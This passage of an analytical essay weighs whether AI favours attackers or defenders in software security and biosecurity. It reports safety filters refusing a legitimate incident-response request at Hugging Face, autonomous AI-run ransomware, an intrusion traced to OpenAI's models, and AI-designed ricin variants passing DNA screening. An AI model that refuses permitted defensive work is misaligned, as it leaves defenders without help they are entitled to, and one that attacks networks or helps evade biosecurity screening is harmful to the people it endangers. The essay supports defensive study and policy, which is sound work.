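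OpenAI's number is the least informative because it counts what the scanner flagged. it-daily reports that OpenAI's audits of open-source projects led to 14 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws. The Chrome and Firefox numbers are much better evidence because someone judged each of those flaws worth fixing. They show that a well-staffed owner can repair hundreds of flaws, though not what share of the known flaws is still open.

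Google also scans new code for Chrome every day, and in May 2026 this blocked more than 20 flaws from reaching users.

The remaining delay in updating Chrome comes from people not restarting their browsers after an update reaches their computers. Google says this delay can add significantly to the risk, and it is working on updates that don't need a restart.

### Volunteers with other people's findings

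Anthropic has also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. It passes some of the results to outside security firms, which check whether the flaws are real before anyone troubles the maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the counts for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
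|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The repaired share of reported flaws has doubled, but the number still open has tripled. Over the same months, Anthropic added about 149 reports a week, while maintainers repaired about 23 flaws a week. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to repair the flaws still open, even if Anthropic reported no more.

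Some of the improvement in the share comes from a change in counting, because Anthropic found before the November count that many reported flaws were duplicates and stopped counting them (*About this dashboard*, 2026). However, maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so it is unfair to expect repairs for flaws reported in October. To allow for this, suppose that all 629 repairs were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even then, maintainers would have repaired only 39% of those flaws more than five months later. The real figure is probably lower, because some repairs must be for newer reports, but removing duplicates from the May total would raise it, as would including repairs that Anthropic missed.

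In the simple model of a program with 100 flaws, better tools keep making things worse unless the defender repairs more than half of the flaws it finds, and these projects seem to repair far less than that. The comparison is a little harsh, because attackers may never find many of these flaws. But people do find the same flaws independently. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counts 18 flaws that somebody had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Anyone who found those flaws could have used them in an attack instead of repairing them.

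Garrity, who works for the security-data company VulnCheck, also found problems in Anthropic's records. In late summer, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high-severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic PR move and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He wrote that before most of the ledger was public, but the discrepancies Garrity found are a reason to treat the repair figures as approximate.

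### The load on maintainers

A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they can't keep up. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Maintainers who receive unchecked reports have to separate the real flaws from the false ones themselves.

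Outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but the burden on maintainers is heavier than that figure suggests. It includes duplicates and flaws the maintainer will probably never fix, for instance because nobody can normally reach the faulty code. Results were worse for curl, which Daniel Stenberg leads. Garrity recounts that of five flaws Mythos reported in curl, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Maintainers also receive lower-quality reports from other people's AI tools. According to Patch Day Alert's blog post *Daybreak shipped without a single number of its own*, Stenberg closed curl's reward programme in January 2026 after receiving seven AI-generated reports in a week, none of which described a real vulnerability.

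The companies have started to provide engineers as well as bug reports. OpenAI pays security engineers, including some from the firm Trail of Bits, to check findings and write repairs with the maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 repairs across 19 projects in the first week. This is better than sending only warnings, because the maintainers receive a checked repair that they can accept or reject. Google and others have given $12.5 million to a project that helps maintainers respond to reports.

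The $1 billion that OpenAI has promised to defenders is a much larger sum, but it pays for six months of subsidised access to the company's own models. That access makes it cheaper to search for flaws, which is already cheap compared with the rest of the work. The models can also help sort reports and write patches, as they do at Google, but someone who knows the program still has to decide whether each change is right.

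This evidence counts against giving everyone a better scanner and doing nothing else. It also counts against relying on restricting access, because the same maintainers will still be short of time when attackers get an equivalent model.

### Small organisations and machines nobody can update

Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators of critical infrastructure often run customised equipment on which patches are hard to test or impossible to install. Some operators don't understand how the AI systems would work for them, some think their own staff are good enough, and others can't get permission. Theori, which came third in DARPA's competition, had signed agreements with fewer than five such operators. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher there, said red tape had been the biggest limitation.

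These operators all had access to the tools, since DARPA had offered introductions and the software was free. Broad access alone therefore did little for them. The best results so far came from people working directly with suppliers. Trail of Bits and the US health department searched medical devices for flaws, and a researcher at the company said that healthcare providers and manufacturers had repaired many of the flaws. The devices run on machine code, which is harder for AI to read than source code, so the company had to build a new system.

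Infrastructure operators benefit indirectly when maintainers repair open-source components that suppliers use. But if the supplier has gone out of business, the repair may never reach the operator's machine. The operator then has to disconnect the machine, replace it, or put another device in front of it to block attacks, and none of these requires a model that finds new flaws.

### What attackers have gained

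Attackers have improved too, though there is less public evidence about them. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated multistep attacks that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses to test models. The result is serious because the model got through every stage without an expert to connect them. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone was monitoring the simulated networks for failed attempts, as a real bank would.

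Only a few real AI-run attacks have been documented so far, fewer than the test results would suggest. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Sysdig said it had recorded the first fully autonomous ransomware attack and had then found a new version of the same software that targeted companies' AI models. There may be many more such attacks, since victims often can't tell whether a person or a program carried them out.

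The greatest danger comes just after a flaw becomes known. In an open-source program, the patch is public, so an attacker can study it to find the flaw. The PaperCut attacker's agents needed under four hours, while Google needs one to two days to release a patch and even an attentive volunteer may need two weeks. These times come from different kinds of software, and the attacker's time comes from a single campaign, but they suggest that defenders also need protections that work before a patch arrives, such as requiring a second proof of identity and keeping good records of network activity.

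### The Hugging Face lockout

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the defenders' own account of the July 2026 break-in. The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, had flagged the break-in. The security team then needed to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the intruder had reached, which credentials it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys.

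The team first sent the material to leading AI models through their providers' commercial services, but safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The team then ran Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. AI agents using it reconstructed the timeline in hours, which Hugging Face says would usually take days.

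Hugging Face had access to capable enough models, but they refused to do this job. This corrects Philip Rathle's version, in which the company couldn't get access to such models.

Hugging Face didn't know at the time that the intruder came from OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed this a few days later (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini after the incident that attackers already use agents and ignore guardrails, that "defenders need the same capabilities", and that open source is the fastest way to provide them. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own post, writing that the incident is "not an argument against safety measures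 on hosted models".

The caution is justified. The case shows that a filter can lock out a legitimate defender in an emergency and that an open model can be good enough for the job. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Hugging Face published no comparison of GLM-5.2's work with that of another model or a human team. The job was also unusually safe to allow, because reading a log requires a model to understand attacks but not to invent new ones. A provider could permit it without offering a tool that breaks into networks, so the case is a weak argument for releasing the most capable attack models. The attack came from models that belonged to the company testing them, not from a criminal, so no limit on public access could have stopped it.

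### Whether trusted access would have solved it

Vetted access was already available when the attack happened. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber had existed since February, and by May Anthropic had started a Cyber Verification Program that lifts some safeguards for security professionals doing legitimate work. Hugging Face doesn't say which providers it tried or whether it had applied to either program. If it had joined one before the attack, the filters might well have let the log through.

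Hugging Face would still have had to send the log, which referred to some of its own credentials, to another company. The team saw keeping this data on its own machines as a second benefit of GLM-5.2. With an approved OpenAI account, it would have unknowingly sent the evidence to the company whose models had attacked it. A contract that stops a provider from keeping requests would reduce this problem, but some defenders would still have to trust a supplier they had reason to doubt.

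Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test, before an incident happens, a model that they can run themselves. That is good advice for a company with its own servers and AI specialists. In the comments, one reader asked whether a smaller company without such hardware was "flapping in the breeze", and another replied that four small desktop AI computers would be enough. Even if that is right, a small organization such as a clinic would still need someone who knew what to ask the model. It would do better to hire a security firm that has already chosen and tested one.

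Trusted access would probably have fixed the refusals, and an open-weight model also solved the confidentiality problem. Neither solution requires the open model to be the best in the world. Sherman adds that if the US government had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have been left with only the American models that refused to help. An American open-weight model of similar ability would also have avoided that problem.

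### Tools or agents

Supporters of tool AI want people to make the key decisions, which is harder when defence moves at this speed. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 fits that aim fairly well, because the agents had one bounded task, reading a log, and the security team used their findings. Chrome's system also fits, because a developer reviews each repair, and the agents that search the code work on locked-down machines without general internet access.

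The systems in DARPA's competition are a harder case because they spent almost six days choosing what to search, writing patches and submitting them without a person involved. They couldn't, however, leave the tasks they had been given.

As finding vulnerabilities takes less work, human review takes up more of the total time, so companies have a growing reason to skip it. Google Cloud, which sells CodeMender to businesses, says customers can eliminate the bottlenecks caused by manual verification and patching "while keeping developers in the loop". These goals conflict, because much of the bottleneck remains if developers read every repair carefully. If they approve hundreds without reading them, they aren't making the decisions. Given how many patches passed the automatic tests and were still wrong, letting AI install its own repairs on a hospital's equipment would be reckless. Letting AI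 act alone is easier to defend when somebody can quickly undo the action, as when it disconnects a suspicious laptop.

### Commercial interests

Almost everyone who publishes evidence about these tools has a commercial interest in the subject. Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before the attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell tools that find and repair flaws. Theori sells its own system to businesses, and Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that AI can now do in hours an assessment that used to take several people six months. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warned that companies might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on Claude and find only trivial bugs. His company offers a free alternative and later partnered with OpenAI.

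Sceptics have commercial interests too, since VulnCheck sells information about which flaws matter most. These interests don't make the figures false, but they affect which figures exist. A company promoting a scanner counts the flaws it finds, while nobody gains much from publishing how many clinics never installed the patch. The most trustworthy figures are those outsiders can check, such as Chrome's, because Google publicly documents every security bug that reaches the browser's main release.

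### What would settle it

All of these figures count flaws or repairs. People who run hospitals care about break-ins, which could increase even if maintainers repaired ten times as many flaws as before. The best test would compare losses from break-ins before and after a capability became public. One possible dividing line is Z.AI's release of GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, since Forlini cites a report that the model matched some leading closed models of the time.

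Researchers could compare the year before with the year after on these measures:

- losses from break-ins, preferably from insurance claims, since many victims never go public
- the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first attack that uses it
- the time until 90% of affected machines have the repair

They should do this separately for software that updates itself, projects that volunteers maintain, and equipment that is hard to update. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because closed models improved during the same period. It would help to compare organisations that depended on similar software but differed in how quickly they could install patches.

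If Saxe is right that defenders gain more, losses should fall or stay level even at organisations that are slow to patch, whereas they should rise at water companies and hospitals, even as browsers get safer, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about old infrastructure. Governments would then have good reason to support wide access to scanners for software that updates itself, and to delay releasing models that can carry out whole attacks until the organisations slowest to patch had some protection.

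## Whether biology favours the attacker

Software defenders do best when they can fix a flaw quickly and send the fix to everyone who needs it. In biology both steps are slow, which is the main reason many people think the field favours the attacker.

A pathogen copies itself, so an outbreak can grow at no further expense to the attacker, while defenders have to pay for every dose, mask and hospital bed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the Black Death killed about half of Europe's population without any human engineering, and fear that AI could help people make pathogens that are harder to detect and treat. Developers can't patch people remotely, as they can software, so they have to invent a countermeasure, test it on thousands of volunteers and find factories to make it. Health workers then have to bring it to billions of people, some of whom will refuse it.

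Attackers have problems too. A contagious weapon may kill people on their own side, which deters most states and political groups, but not those Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Attackers also have no easy way to find out beforehand whether a new pathogen would spread between people.

### From genome to vaccine

Covid-19 shows how long the defender's steps take even when they go well. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. Its first trial volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their trial results on 9 November, and Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome came out. No earlier vaccine against a new disease had been developed nearly as fast. Even so, at the end of 2021 fewer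 than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

The 100 Days Mission, which began during Britain's presidency of the G7 in 2021, aims to be ready to produce tests, treatments and vaccines at scale within 100 days of identifying a dangerous virus, according to *100 Days Mission* by CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine research. For covid-19, the deadline would have been 20 April 2020.

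The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) says the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding fell again in the 2024 financial year, and in 2025 the United States closed programmes for new vaccines and antiviral drugs. Treatments are the weakest area, with few candidates reaching mid-stage trials. Test developers often can't get virus samples. The secretariat also warns that the systems for starting all this work at once in an emergency have not been tested enough.

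AI already helps design vaccines, find new uses for old drugs, and monitor disease. But design took only two of the 326 days needed to develop a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, so doing it faster would have saved almost no time. AI could save more time by picking candidates less likely to fail in trials, or by finding antiviral drugs, where the search for a good molecule can take years.

### Defences that work on any airborne germ

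Some defences don't depend on knowing what the germ is. Filters and ventilation remove it from the air, masks keep people from breathing it in, and germicidal ultraviolet light kills it. *Physical Defenses*, by the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio, stresses that such measures reduce transmission immediately, while a vaccine is still in development. Protecting health workers and emergency crews this way also keeps hospitals running.

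Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks, goes further and argues that measures of this kind could one day immediately contain any natural pandemic or biological attack, at falling cost. They have little dual use, and countries can put them in place before an attack. If he is right, the danger from biology is temporary, and Sotos's calculation of yearly risk applies only until people have built the defences.

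A little arithmetic shows how much these defences could do. The reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects, and an outbreak shrinks when it is below one. Suppose air cleaning removes a share a of transmission, and a share c of people take precautions that are e effective. A starting number R₀ then becomes

R₀ × (1 − a) × (1 − ce)

If each infected person initially infects 3 others on average, air cleaning that halves transmission reduces that average to 1.5. If 60% of people also take precautions that are 60% effective, the average falls by another 36%, to 0.96.

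| Starting number | With air cleaning | With precautions as well | New infections in the 20th round, from one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.96 | Fewer than one on average |
| 6 | 3 | 1.92 | About 460,000 |

The same measures therefore stop one outbreak but fail to stop a more contagious one. Air cleaning would have to remove about 74% of transmission to stop the second outbreak if the other precautions stayed the same.

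Slowing a virus without stopping it still helps, because it gives vaccine makers time. If each round of infection takes five days, 100 days contain 20 rounds. At a reproduction number of 3, one case would lead to billions of infections by then (in reality, growth would slow sooner as fewer people were left to infect), and a vaccine that arrived on day 100 would be too late for most of them. At 1.5, the 20th round would have only about 3,300 new infections, or 3.3 million if an attacker had infected 1,000 people at the start.

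A reproduction number of 0.96 is also only just low enough to end an outbreak. A thousand patients would lead to about 24,000 more infections before the outbreak died out. The masks and filters in Buterin's story about 2042 would have to work considerably better than those in the example. If each round of infection takes five days, the reproduction number would have to be about 0.56 for new cases to fall from 1,000 to one in the two months his story allows.

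None of this helps much against a germ that spreads through food, water or touch. Detection matters as well. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) distinguishes "stealth" pandemics, which spread widely before anyone notices them, from fast "wildfire" ones. People won't put on masks against an outbreak they haven't heard of, but filters that run all the time would still slow it. Broad genetic testing of wastewater might reveal a stealth outbreak.

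The balance therefore depends partly on which defences people have put in place. Clean air and stocks of good masks could be enough for defenders to win against many airborne germs. Without these measures, an attacker with a contagious germ has a large advantage, and most buildings today have no special protection.

Nearly all of these defences are equipment. AI could help by spotting an unfamiliar sequence in wastewater data or by working out where a building's air is worst, but a filter cleans the air without AI. These defences are therefore no reason to release a model that is good at virology.

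### What a laboratory trial found

Until these defences exist, much of the protection against biological weapons comes from how few people could make one. Whether AI is changing that depends on uplift, which is how much more someone can do with AI than without it.

AI models do very well on written tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Zhang (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

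The best evidence about hands-on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants attempted tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught them the techniques. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off.

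Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). We can conclude very little from that difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 experts and successful forecasters, who expected higher rates of 27% with AI and 12% without (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

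After seeing the main result, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success, but a much larger effect is unlikely for the models and users studied. People with AI also got further in most procedures and learned to grow cells about six days sooner. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's trust in the models declined over the two months.

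### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One reading of the trial is that biology requires practical skill, which a chatbot can't supply. If so, better models won't make novices much more dangerous. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis for SecureBio and the think tank RAND, found that the models had also given a lot of wrong advice.

One of the tasks began with choices that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 of the 60 AI users who got that far chose correctly, but according to their laboratory notebooks, only 29 used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. People who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole. Rodriguez and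 colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that people can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks or months, as thousands of students do every year, while learning to diagnose an entirely new problem takes years. They think an attacker might need only the basics. Nearly all of Hong's novices failed, despite having four hours a day for eight weeks. This suggests that the basics are harder to combine than to learn individually, though a determined attacker could practise for longer.

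Participants in the trial also had an easier job than an attacker would, because the trial provided a laboratory, supplies and simplified tasks, and never required them to join the steps into one project. But it may have understated what AI can do, since participants had only four hours of training in using the models and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues say their result isn't an estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models.

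It is therefore good evidence that test scores overstated how much mid-2025 models could help an untrained person do lab work. It is weak evidence about late-2026 models and no evidence about trained scientists.

### What developers say about newer models

Anthropic has also run smaller trials. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports no evidence that Claude helped in a 2024 test of basic laboratory work. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those with only the internet. Hong's AI group also had Opus 4, so the same model helped people plan without clearly helping them carry out the work.

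By June 2026, Anthropic was treating Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic expected the weaker Sonnet 5 to give only limited help to people who lacked the skills, and was unsure how much it might speed up people who had them.

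Anthropic made these judgements about its own products, and it treats a model as dangerous partly as a precaution. It has a commercial reason to find its models safe enough to sell, but also one to advertise how capable they are. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the newer Mythos 5.1 from outside the company, asks for more tests with human participants and for independent risk assessments.

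Experts may pose a greater risk than novices. Most of Hong's participants were stopped by a lack of practical skills, which a trained biologist already has. A trained biologist can also tell when a model's advice is wrong. Último Segundo reports that in 2026 Anthropic stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons, though the report doesn't establish that any of the scientists meant harm. Anthropic could intervene only because it hosts the models.

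### Better trials, and drills

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the trial's senior researchers, recommends new trials every six months and says the main obstacle is finding capable staff, not money. It also calls for pilot studies of experts, which would be harder to design.

The new trials would need to be larger, or use tasks that more people can finish. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% with it, researchers need about 600 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab might be able to pay for such trials. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies whose models it tested could provide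 two-thirds of its money.

If current models made novices several times as likely to succeed, or let trained biologists do work that used to need a team, there would be a strong case for withholding those abilities until better defences were in place. If repeated trials found little effect in either group, restrictions would prevent little harm and would still slow medical research.

The other measurements concern the defender. Governments could run drills with a harmless virus, timing each step from genome to tested vaccine and from there to the first hundred million doses. They could also fit air cleaning in some schools and offices, leave similar ones as they are, and compare how many people fall ill. A vaccine in 100 days and air cleaning that reliably halved transmission would answer much of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument for airborne germs like the first one in the table. A germ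 like the second would require a faster vaccine or much cleaner air.

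## Which biodefence AI tools can be given to everyone

Unlike air filters, AI tools for biodefence vary a great deal in how much they could help an attacker. A program that notices an unfamiliar virus in sewage is almost as harmless as a filter, but one that designs proteins can help its user make a medicine or a toxin. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Does the tool detect and protect, or does it design? A detector deals with germs that already exist. A design tool might supply a new one.
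2. Would the tool's outputs or mistakes show an attacker what escapes notice? A burglar who owns the same alarm as his victim can practise on it at home.
3. Does the benefit depend on having many users? Catching outbreaks early takes monitoring in thousands of towns, while designing a vaccine takes a few good teams.
4. Could a hosted service deliver the same benefit? If it could, downloadable copies add little for the public, and the provider of a hosted tool can still watch for misuse.

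If a tool detects threats, reveals little that would help attackers and works better with more users, its developers should publish it. The hard cases are tools for which these criteria conflict, such as a detector that everybody needs but that attackers could use to practise evading detection. Hosting the tool instead of publishing it often resolves the conflict, provided that users trust the host.

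### Matching access to risk

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, has published a plan for "managed access", biology's version of the trusted-access programmes for hacking tools. The plan, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), sorts tools into four levels by how much they could help someone do harm. The rules are one step looser if the developer hosts the tool instead of handing over the model.

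| Potential for misuse | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| Low | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Everyone |
| Medium | The same users, if they have a reason to need it | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
| High | The same users, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same users, if they have a reason to need it |

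A developer can check an affiliation simply by confirming an institutional email address. To check a reason, it might look at identity documents and publications, and to check a project, it might ask for grant papers or call a colleague.

These checks matter more than they would for a chatbot. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a model trained on biological data can't recognize its user's intent or refuse a request. Chatbots can refuse, and *BioTIER* (2026) offers developers test questions for deciding when they should. Under its scheme, developers would leave a very small set of the most dangerous topics out of training, and models would refuse to discuss them with general users. Verified researchers could ask about a second set, and everyone would get answers to the rest.

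The weak point of NTI's plan is how to rate each tool's risk. Carter and Butchello would probably put a general model trained on many species, and never tested in a laboratory, in the low risk tier. They would put a model trained on dangerous pathogens, and checked against new experiments, in the high one. Most tools fall between these examples. Carter and Butchello admit that best practices for rating tools don't exist yet and that many developers have no biosecurity expert to ask. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, says the organisation will next define the risk tiers more clearly and help build a platform to demonstrate managed access.

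### Six kinds of tool

Tools that only detect pathogens are the clearest candidates for release to everyone. Metagenomic detection reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one germ at a time, so it can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. The software is useful only with data. Even *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which proposes tight controls on pathogen data, would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly then does so much good.

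Design tools can protect people too. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* reports that some groups have designed proteins that bind to the influenza and Covid viruses, which could lead to treatments or better tests. CEPI, the vaccine coalition, is building a platform of data and AI tools for researchers, health officials and manufacturers around the world. Access to each item will depend on how much harm it could do.

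| Tool | Gain from wide release | What an attacker would learn | Would hosting do? | Recommended access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak and wastewater analysis | More places monitored, and faster local action | Roughly where monitoring is thin | Often, unless health data must stay in the country | Open under NTI's criteria if misuse potential is very low; outbreak data free of special controls (Bloomfield and colleagues) |
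| Metagenomic detection | Unfamiliar germs noticed sooner | Roughly how sensitive the monitoring is | Partly, since some sites have poor connections | Open under NTI's criteria if misuse potential is very low |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Large, because one company that doesn't screen weakens the rest | Which orders raise no alarm | Yes, if companies trust the host | Developers disagree: open software or a hosted service with a secret list |
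| Protein-structure prediction | Cheaper basic research and drug discovery | Some help in judging a design | For most users | AlphaFold 3: hosted for all, weights for non-commercial researchers |
| Vaccine and antibody design | Faster candidates, though trials stay slow | Some of what makes a virus harder to stop | For most users, but not for those who adapt the model | Tiered by risk (CEPI, Carter and Butchello) |
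| General biological design | New drugs, enzymes and crops | Possibly, designs for harmful proteins or viruses | For much research | Tiered by risk (Carter and Butchello); ESM3: full model hosted, smaller one open |

For the tools in the first two rows, health agencies can publish the software and keep its local settings private. Knowing how the software sorts genetic sequences barely helps an attacker, but knowing which cities test their sewage and what triggers an alarm might help.

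The limits on access to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, may have little to do with security. Carter and Butchello note that companies also have commercial reasons for holding models back. The added risk of releasing AlphaFold 3's weights is probably modest, since anyone can already download the weights of its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, for free.

The last row is the most worrying because the models are improving quickly. In April 2025, an American scientific academy reported that AI tools couldn't design a virus from scratch. According to *ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect AI-enabled threats, scientists published the first working genomes written entirely by AI that September. The genomes were for a virus that infects bacteria, not people, and they resembled the natural virus closely enough for existing screening to recognise them.

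### How companies screen DNA orders

Someone who has designed a protein on a computer still needs the DNA that encodes it, and most people buy DNA from companies that make it to order. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins, and staff review any close match. The company also checks the customer. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the risk depends on who is ordering, what they order, and why.

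In 2024, *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues) reported that no country legally required such screening. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have since put forward guidance or legislation.

Wheeler and colleagues describe the Common Mechanism, a free, open-source screening program. Its home is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. The program works in three steps:

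- It compares the order with statistical profiles of known dangerous sequences, which also cover many variants of them.
- It finds the organism that matches the order best and looks it up on international control lists.
- If the match is a listed organism other than a virus, it checks whether the gene is a harmless one, such as a gene that nearly all bacteria need to live.

The program flags suspicious orders for a person to review.

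Companies often promise never to show customers' sequences to anyone else, and they can keep that promise by running an open program on their own computers. They pay only for the computing. Foreign governments can read the code to confirm that it sends no data abroad. This matters because the American government funded earlier tools that had close ties to its defence and intelligence agencies, and export controls limited who could have them.

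An attacker can study the program in private, as Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that the program recognises a wide range of variants, and that outsiders can find its weaknesses and help fix them, as they do with open-source security software. They also limited the first database to public information about regulated pathogens and toxins, both to win international agreement and to avoid publishing a guide to dangerous sequences. They concede that this covers only a fraction of the sequences that somebody could misuse.

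SecureDNA, which is also free, keeps its list of hazards secret. A DNA synthesis company cryptographically scrambles the customer's sequence before sending it to SecureDNA's servers, which compare it with a list scrambled in the same way. The company learns whether the order matches a hazard but can't read the list, and SecureDNA can't read the order. SecureDNA's operators can therefore add a newly discovered threat for every user at once without disclosing it publicly. But companies have to rely on servers that someone else runs, and outsiders can't easily check what is on the list or who decided to put it there.

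A weaker tool that almost every company uses can protect people better than a stronger one that some companies refuse. Suppose attackers choose companies at random, and companies that fill 80% of orders use a tool that catches 97% of the dangerous ones. If the rest don't screen, about 78% of dangerous orders are caught. A tool that catches only 90% but covers 95% of orders would catch about 86%. Attackers don't actually choose at random, so the companies that don't screen matter even more than in this invented example. This is a good argument for free tools, though a legal requirement would do more to get the remaining companies to screen.

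Wheeler and colleagues expect that later databases containing less familiar sequences may have to be restricted to approved users. A company could also use both designs, running the open program with its public list and sending the same order, scrambled, to a service with a secret list.

### Screening against AI-designed proteins

Most screening looks for similarity to known sequences, but AI can design a protein that has a quite different sequence from a natural one and may still do the same job. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the protein designer David Baker tried this with ricin, a plant poison. The Tech (2025) reports that they used AI to write altered versions of ricin's genetic code and submitted them to four DNA companies, whose screening passed nearly all of them.

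Horvitz, Wittmann and a larger group then worked with four suppliers to test and repair their screening tools. They published the results in *Science* in October 2025. *The Paraphrase Project* reports that the repairs greatly improved the tools' ability to flag altered sequences. On average, the repaired tools caught about 97% of the altered sequences that computer predictions rated most likely to work. The group did the study on computers, so a sequence the tools missed might not have made a working toxin.

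Two later studies are reassuring about current design tools. In the first, scientists made altered versions of harmless proteins in a laboratory. The results suggest that current AI tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade repaired screening while keeping it working. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) gave four repaired tools a harder version of the original test. Two did well without changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. One of the upgraded tools had been raising too many false alarms, which is a serious fault because staff have to review each one.

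Wittmann and colleagues still expect screening by similarity to get worse as design tools improve. They want software that predicts what a sequence does instead of what it resembles, but none is ready for companies to use. *Beyond sequence similarity* makes the same case and adds that current methods also flag harmless sequences that come from regulated organisms.

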